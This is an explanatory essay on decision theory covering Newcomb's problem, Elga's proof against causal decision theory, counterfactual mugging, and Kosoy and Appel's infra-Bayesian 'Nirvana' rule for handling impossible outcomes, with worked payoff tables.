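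The values of your options also jump suddenly in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time and you think the second box is as likely to be full as empty. If you are certain that the past and the laws make one of your acts 99.99% likely but don't guarantee it, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If you become certain that they do guarantee it, the values change to 990,000 and 11,000.

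Kment replies that the relevant probabilities do change abruptly. Once you are certain the facts settle your act, assuming an act is possible means assuming you do it, which is strong evidence about the box. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump implausible is likely to question the rule this explanation relies on.

A program that knows it is deterministic would take one box under Kment's rule, even with an imperfect predictor. But suppose it has also proved that it takes both. The probability that taking one box is compatible with the facts is then zero. To apply the rule, the program has to calculate probabilities on the assumption that it is compatible, so it is again dividing zero by zero.

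### Three claims that can't all be true

Each of these answers has to give something up. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that a causal theorist can't keep all three of these attractive claims. The first is that you should endorse a deterministic theory, D, when you think it more likely true than false and care only about being right. The second is that you should take both boxes whenever the case has the structure of Newcomb's problem, even if the past takes the place of the predictor. The third is that an act's value is its expected value under a probability function that supposes the act, as evidential decision theory and the usual forms of causal decision theory assume.

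The proof uses two bets, which you make by raising your hand or keeping it down. In the first, raising it endorses D and keeping it down denies D, and you get 1 if you are right. The second involves the proposition H, that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, guarantees that you raise your hand. You get a large prize M if H is true, and a small bonus T for keeping your hand down. Each row below gives the probabilities when you suppose one of the acts.

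| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros mark impossible outcomes. If D is true and you raise your hand, then the past must have guaranteed that you would, so H is true as well. If D is true and you keep your hand down, H must be false.

1. In the first bet, raising your hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f. If you should endorse D, then a is greater than d + f.
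2. In the second bet, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A causal theorist keeps it down however small T is compared with M, which requires d to be at least a + b.
3. So a is greater than d + f, which is at least d, which is at least a + b, which is at least a. But a can't be greater than itself.

The selective rule and Kment's both give up the second claim, because under both, you raise your hand in the second bet when you are certain of D. Using impossible worlds is one way to give up the third claim, but it brings impossible outcomes back into the calculation. Elga finds all three claims appealing and doesn't choose which to reject. The proof is awkward for a causal theorist who accepts Oesterheld's principle, because the conflict comes from giving the impossible outcomes zero weight.

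### Impossible since when?

An agent can also learn partway through a problem that an outcome is impossible, and the principle's advice then depends on when we apply it. In *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks you to pay.

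You now know that you won't get the 10,000 dollars. If we leave out outcomes that are already impossible when you choose, paying costs you 100 dollars and refusing costs nothing, so you should refuse. Before the toss, however, heads and tails were equally likely, so a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

An updateless agent pays, because it still judges its policy by its view before the toss. When it sees tails, it learns which part of its policy to carry out, but it doesn't change the weights it used to choose that policy. In the earlier view, the heads branch has probability one half, so the agent never had a reason to leave it out. If the agent let the coin change those weights, it would refuse to pay on tails, the predictor would foresee this, and the agent would get nothing on heads. Almost anyone who could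 sign a binding promise before the toss would promise to pay, and the updateless agent acts as though it had done so.

A critic can reply that the coin did land tails, so the agent gets nothing for its 100 dollars. The updateless agent agrees that it loses money in this branch, but it judges its policy by the results under both heads and tails. So both can accept that impossible outcomes are irrelevant and still disagree about whether "impossible" should depend on what the agent knows now or on what it knew before the toss.

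A causal agent might also pay, for a different reason. Suppose the predictor works by simulating you being asked for the money. The simulated agent sees tails even when the real coin has landed heads, so seeing tails doesn't rule out heads. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and you care about what the real person receives, paying is again worth 4,950 dollars. Unlike the updateless argument, this one works only if the predictor runs a simulation you can't tell from reality.

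Choosing an earlier view becomes harder if we replace the coin with a mathematical fact. Suppose the predictor asks for the money if some distant digit of pi is odd, and otherwise pays those who would have handed it over. You calculate the digit and find that it's odd. The case in which the predictor pays was impossible all along, but you didn't know that before the calculation. An updateless agent still hands over the money if the view it uses leaves the digit uncertain. But it can't use a view that leaves all of mathematics uncertain, because it needs some mathematics to work out which policy is best.

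## Counting failed predictions as best when reasoning from the worst case

Someone who has drawn a decision table can easily cross out the impossible outcomes, but an agent that has to learn about its surroundings needs a rule that has the same effect within its own calculations. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed one in 2020 as part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to learn and act in a world too complicated to model in full. Under their *Nirvana rule*, the agent assigns unlimited or maximal reward to any outcome in which a prediction of its behaviour is wrong. The agent ignores these outcomes rather than pursuing them, because it plans for the worst case and an outcome with unlimited reward is never the worst.

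### Planning for the worst of several worlds

A Bayesian agent gives a probability to each of its hypotheses, and each hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. The agent's predictions become accurate if one of the hypotheses is correct. But the world contains the agent itself, and perhaps a predictor that simulates it, so a fully correct hypothesis would be too complex for the agent to use. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor (Appel's username) and Vanessa explain that they want an agent that does well whenever the world has some simple property it can learn, even if it can't learn the rest.

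In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI research, Kosoy gave the example of a world that is an endless sequence of bits. Every second bit is 0, and the others follow no pattern that the agent can compute. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign probabilities to the unpredictable bits, and these may be badly wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Here the set contains all distributions under which every second bit is certain to be 0, so it does not constrain the other bits.

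The agent values a policy by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set, and chooses the policy with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks that distribution. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent can expect at least the value it calculated. It doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable disaster, because it holds many hypotheses with different probabilities, some much more specific than others. For example, if one hypothesis were that the unpredictable bits are usually 1, the agent might occasionally bet on that and stop if it kept losing.

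### Newcomb's problem with the prediction fixed

To represent a predictor, Kosoy and Appel use a family of environments. Each has one prediction written into it, which stays the same whatever the agent does. If the agent acts against that prediction, it goes to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. For Newcomb's problem, this gives two environments:

| | Prediction fixed at one box | Prediction fixed at both boxes |
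|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ |
| Take both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 |

Taking one box gets the lesser of 1,000,000 and infinity, which is 1,000,000. Taking both gets the lesser of infinity and 1,000, which is 1,000. So the agent takes one box.

Neither environment reacts to the agent's policy, but Murphy sees the policy before picking the environment and always avoids the one that leads to Nirvana. The agent therefore plans as if the predictor were accurate. It also never learns anything that contradicts its belief in Nirvana because, as Kosoy told Filan, a good predictor never makes the mistake that would test the belief.

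If the impossible cells keep their ordinary payoffs, worst-case reasoning gives the opposite answer. Taking one box yields 1,000,000 or 0, and taking both yields 1,001,000 or 1,000. The worst cases are 0 and 1,000, so the agent takes both boxes. If we put 0 in both impossible cells, each choice has a worst case of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer either.

More generally, if both impossible cells contain x, the choices tie when x is 1,000 or less. Above 1,000, the agent takes one box, but it undervalues that choice until x reaches 1,000,000. A value of 1,000,000 is therefore enough for this problem, but infinity works without anyone having to know the payoffs.

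In the infinite version, Diffractor and Vanessa allow only policies that contain no randomness of their own. If an agent could decide by tossing a fair coin, any fixed prediction would have a 50% chance of failing. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing the coin would look infinitely good in both environments. An agent can still use a coin, but the coin is part of the environment, where it may be biased or a predictor may be able to read it.

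### Which value makes an impossible case drop out

The rule works because the minimum of any number v and infinity is v. So if we are looking for the worst case, giving an impossible case the value infinity keeps it from affecting the result. If we are looking for the best case, we give it minus infinity instead, because the maximum of v and minus infinity is v.

We can check this with an agent that judges each policy by its best case and counts a failed prediction as minus infinity. If it takes one box, its best case is 1,000,000, because the only other outcome is minus infinity. If it takes both, its best case is 1,000 for the same reason. The agent therefore takes one box again. Kosoy confirmed in a discussion of the theory that this mirror image gives the same behaviour.

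The method fails if a worst-case agent counts a failed prediction as minus infinity, because both choices are then worth minus infinity. Appel describes such an agent as giving up, since every policy is equally good. A best-case agent that counts a failed prediction as plus infinity has the same problem, because both choices are worth plus infinity.

No single value for the impossible cells works for an agent that averages over the cases. Suppose it gives each prediction a probability of one half. Taking one box keeps its value only if its impossible cell contains 1,000,000, while taking both keeps its value only if its impossible cell contains 1,000. To leave these cells out, the agent has to change its probabilities instead, as evidential decision theory does.

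The worst-case and best-case versions agree about Newcomb's problem, so we need another reason to choose between them. Kosoy prefers the worst case because it comes with a guarantee. Suppose a safe option pays 10, while a risky one pays 100 in one environment and loses 100 in another. A worst-case agent takes the safe option and gets 10 in either environment. A best-case agent takes the risky option because it might pay 100. Its calculation guarantees nothing, since it could lose 100 instead.

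### When the agent selects among its own actions

The agent is also a selector, since it looks for the best of its own actions. An action with the bottom value drops out of that comparison, which is how A went wrong in the 5-and-10 problem when it valued the 10 at 0. Leaving out a false prediction that can't occur is useful, but an agent that leaves out one of its own actions may make that action impossible by doing so. If the agent instead gives the action the top value, it takes that action, as under the chicken rule.

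The Nirvana rule can also make an agent behave this way. Suppose A's hypothesis contained only one environment, in which the prediction is fixed at taking the 5. Taking the 10 would lead to Nirvana there, so A would take the 10. If the hypothesis has one environment for each prediction, A takes the 10 for the ordinary reason that it is worth more. The worst case is 5 (the lesser of 5 and infinity) if A takes the 5, and 10 (the lesser of infinity and 10) if A takes the 10.

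Kosoy and Appel therefore require that for every policy, Murphy can find some environment in which that policy doesn't lead to Nirvana. Without this condition, the agent would ignore everything else in pursuit of an infinite reward that it will never get.

### Where the top value comes from

One critic asks why we don't simply cross out the impossible cells by hand, since adding an infinite reward and then ignoring it seems only to reproduce what we assumed. Kosoy first answers that the agent isn't given a table and has to learn a workable model from experience. It can learn the model "something here makes predictions, and I would go to Nirvana if one failed." According to Kosoy, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can solve the original Newcomb's problem when it plays repeatedly, but not every repeated problem of this type. Kosoy presents the infra-Bayesian agent as a standard for learning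 algorithms to meet, not as a finished algorithm.

The other answer is that the top value follows from the mathematics. In a note added later, Diffractor and Vanessa say the rule started as a "weird hack that happens to work" but turned out to follow from a more elegant version of the theory.

The derivation begins by viewing the world from outside, where the agent's own behaviour is also uncertain. To find out what happens if it takes action *a*, the agent keeps the histories in which it does so and discards the others. This is ordinary updating, except that the agent doesn't rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. An agent with a set of distributions must also decide how much the discarded histories should count.

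Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and a pays 0.5 whenever the agent does it. The probability of a is 0.2 under one distribution and 0.9 under another. If discarded histories count as 0, the two distributions give values of 0.1 and 0.45. The worst case then comes from the distribution under which the agent probably doesn't do a, which is a poor guide to what a leads to. If discarded histories count as 1, the values are

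- 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.9
- 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55

and the worst case comes from the distribution under which a is likely. This is a good reason for using the top value, and it doesn't mention predictors at all.

If every distribution gives *a* probability zero, only discarded histories remain, and *a* gets a value of 1. When rewards have no upper limit, the corresponding update leaves an empty set of distributions. Adding a member to a set can never raise its minimum, so mathematicians treat the minimum of an empty set as infinity. Kosoy told Filan that this explains the infinite reward, because the theory represents a contradiction as an empty set.

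### The cosmic-ray problem again

Counting discarded histories as best can make an action attractive just because it is unlikely. In the cosmic-ray problem, suppose A has a single distribution. Under it, A takes the 5 with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 a fault makes A take the 10 and does 8 dollars of damage. With 10 dollars as the top value, taking the 10 is worth 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.92, and taking the 5 is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = 5.05.

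A takes the 10-dollar bill, but for a bad reason. If the bill were a blank piece of paper, taking it would still be worth 0.01 × (−8) + 0.99 × 10 = 9.82. Appel gives a more alarming example of an agent that launches nuclear weapons because it was confident it wouldn't.

Appel's remedy is to leave the agent's choice open by including a distribution for each decision. A decides on the 5 under the first distribution and on the 10 under the second, and in each a fault reverses the decision 1% of the time. Taking the real 10-dollar bill is still worth 9.92, but taking the blank paper is now worth only 0.1, because under the second distribution A almost certainly takes it and gets nothing. Taking the 5 is worth 5.05 in both cases, so A takes the real bill and leaves the paper.

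The set can also represent a world in which deciding to take the 10 causes the cosmic rays. Under one distribution A is certain to take the 5, and under the other it is certain to take the 10 and suffer the damage. Taking the 10 is worth the lesser of 10 and 2, which is 2, so A correctly takes the 5. The method doesn't show whether the rays depend on A's decision, but A chooses sensibly once it has a view about that.

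### What an observation rules out

An agent shouldn't give the best possible value to every case it has ruled out. When an observation rules out a case, an infra-Bayesian agent still counts what its policy would have earned there. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with an agent that sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads", and if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

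Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. This earns 0.5 on average in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up earns 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, so its worst case is 0.25.

Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores what would have happened on tails, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so it has no reason to prefer either. But on tails its plan would have earned 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, which contribute 0.5 and 0.25 to its average. If the agent keeps these amounts, "tails" is worth the lesser of 0.5 and 0.75, and "heads" the lesser of 1 and 0.25, so it answers "tails" as planned. Counting the outcome that didn't happen in this way also makes an infra-Bayesian agent pay in counterfactual mugging.

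### Removing Nirvana from the theory

Kosoy and Appel now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* as an introduction instead of their original posts, whose notation is obsolete. A newer, "fuzzy" version of the theory needs no Nirvana state. In this version, the agent tries to minimise its loss, with 0 as the best possible result, and the probabilities in a hypothesis may add up to less than 1. When the agent acts against a fixed prediction, the probability of that branch disappears. The branch then adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts the same as the best result.

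In XOR Blackmail, for example, there is again a 1% chance of termites that would cost the owner 1,000,000 dollars, and the owner may get a letter demanding 1,000. If the owner's policy is to pay and the prediction is also fixed at paying, the letter comes only when there are no termites, and the expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 dollars. If the prediction is instead fixed at refusing, the letter comes only when there are termites, and the owner's payment contradicts the prediction. That case then adds no loss, so the expected loss is 0. The worst-case expected loss of paying is therefore 10,990 dollars.

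Now suppose the policy is to refuse. If the prediction is fixed at refusing, the owner loses money only if there are termites, and the expected loss is 10,000. If it is fixed at paying, the letter comes when there are no termites, the refusal contradicts the prediction, and that branch disappears. The termite branch remains, so the expected loss is again 10,000. The owner should refuse, based on the same two totals that functional decision theory compares. The hypothesis needs to include which acts would contradict which predictions, but the owner doesn't need a graph showing what depends on its algorithm.

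### A full box that the agent never sees

The rule runs into trouble in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A perfect predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take one box if the second is full and both if it is empty, which earns 1,000,000. With the Nirvana rule, the payoffs are:

| Policy | Prediction: one box if full, so the box is full | Prediction: both if full, so the box is empty |
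|---|---|---|
| One if full, both if empty | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Both either way | ∞ | 1,000 |
| One either way | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Both if full, one if empty | ∞ | 0 |

The first two policies both have a worst case of 1,000, so the agent may choose either. Against the actual predictor, the agent earns 1,000,000 with the first and 1,000 with the second.

The problem is in the first row. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes after seeing that the second is full, it leaves the second box empty. The agent then never gets to prove the prediction wrong, so it never reaches Nirvana, and Murphy has no reason to avoid this environment.

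The rule does work if the prediction is about what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box. Suppose the predictor leaves the second box empty only if it expects the agent to take both on seeing it empty. An agent that would take just the empty box can't see one, because its choice would prove the prediction wrong. Murphy has to pick the environment where the box is full, and the agent can then take both and get 1,001,000. Appel distinguishes making a bad situation worse so that it never happens, which the rule handles, from making a good situation worse so that it can happen, which the rule doesn't handle if the predictor is perfect.

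### Pseudocausality

The full-box version violates a condition that Kosoy and Appel call *pseudocausality*, which requires that what happens to an agent doesn't depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. To test whether a problem meets this condition, we take a best policy and look for a worse one that differs from it only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. In the transparent problem, an agent that always takes both boxes only sees the second one empty. The best policy also takes both boxes when the second is empty, so the two policies differ only in what they do when it is full, yet the best policy earns 1,000 times as much.

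Kosoy told Filan that pseudocausality might be a test of whether a problem is fair, since anyone can invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. Kosoy says that if an agent repeatedly faces a pseudocausal problem and started with a suitable hypothesis, its rewards approach those of the best policy chosen in advance.

A little noise is enough to make the rule work in the transparent problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time when it expects the agent to take both. If it wrongly expects this of an agent that would take one box, the agent has a 1% chance of finding the box full and proving the prediction wrong. The rule gives that outcome infinite value, so even a 1% chance of it makes the agent's expected value infinite. Murphy therefore avoids the false prediction, and the agent can count on 1,000,000.

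Here it matters whether a failed prediction is worth unlimited reward or only the highest payoff. If it is worth only the highest payoff, 1,001,000, the false prediction gives the best policy a value of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Always taking both boxes has the same worst-case value, so the two policies tie in a single round.

In the fuzzy version, repetition breaks the tie. A contradiction removes the whole run, so all its rounds count as having gone perfectly. A predictor that repeats the same mistake therefore becomes steadily less useful to Murphy. Over two rounds, the best policy has a worst case of 20,900 a round, while always taking both boxes stays at 11,000. As the number of rounds grows, the best policy's worst case approaches 1,000,000 a round. Diffractor and Vanessa describe a general trade-off in which infinite reward covers more problems but has uglier mathematics,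 while maximal reward fits better with theories of learning.

If the predictor makes no mistakes, the agent can add the noise itself by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intends. In this model, the predictor forecasts the agent's intention, accounts for any random reversal, and fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box. Suppose it wrongly expects the agent to intend to take both boxes. When the agent's action will be reversed, the predictor expects it to take only the second box, and so fills it. The agent sees the full box and intends to take only that one, which proves the forecast wrong even though the reversal makes the agent take both. Kosoy called this repair "a little hacky" and thought the same of another, which gives the unseen situations infinitesimal probabilities.

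### How much a learning agent should be able to do

The critic who wanted to cross out the cells by hand thinks the failure with transparent boxes is central, because it suggests that the rule never explained what happens in the impossible cases. Kosoy at first replied that perhaps we shouldn't expect an agent to succeed there. To get the million, the agent has to follow the right policy after seeing something its own assumptions rule out. But an agent that learns has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and then act on the others. Kosoy called ignoring this "too updateless". The critic expected more of learning agents, and Kosoy answered that there is probably a theorem showing it can't be done.

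I put less weight on this reply than on the guarantee for problems that meet the condition, since an agent can recognise in advance that a policy of taking one full box would make it rich. Kosoy also soon corrected part of the reply for infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends the theory to agents that reason about a physical world containing them, as Kosoy explains in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). Pseudocausality isn't quite the right condition for these agents, which would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the transparent problem.

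The physicalist agent would still differ from an updateless agent in more complicated cases. In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the second box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. An updateless agent takes one box. The physicalist agent might take both, because it doesn't consider an agent that pressed the button it never meant to press to be itself, and so treats that agent's choice as unpredictable.
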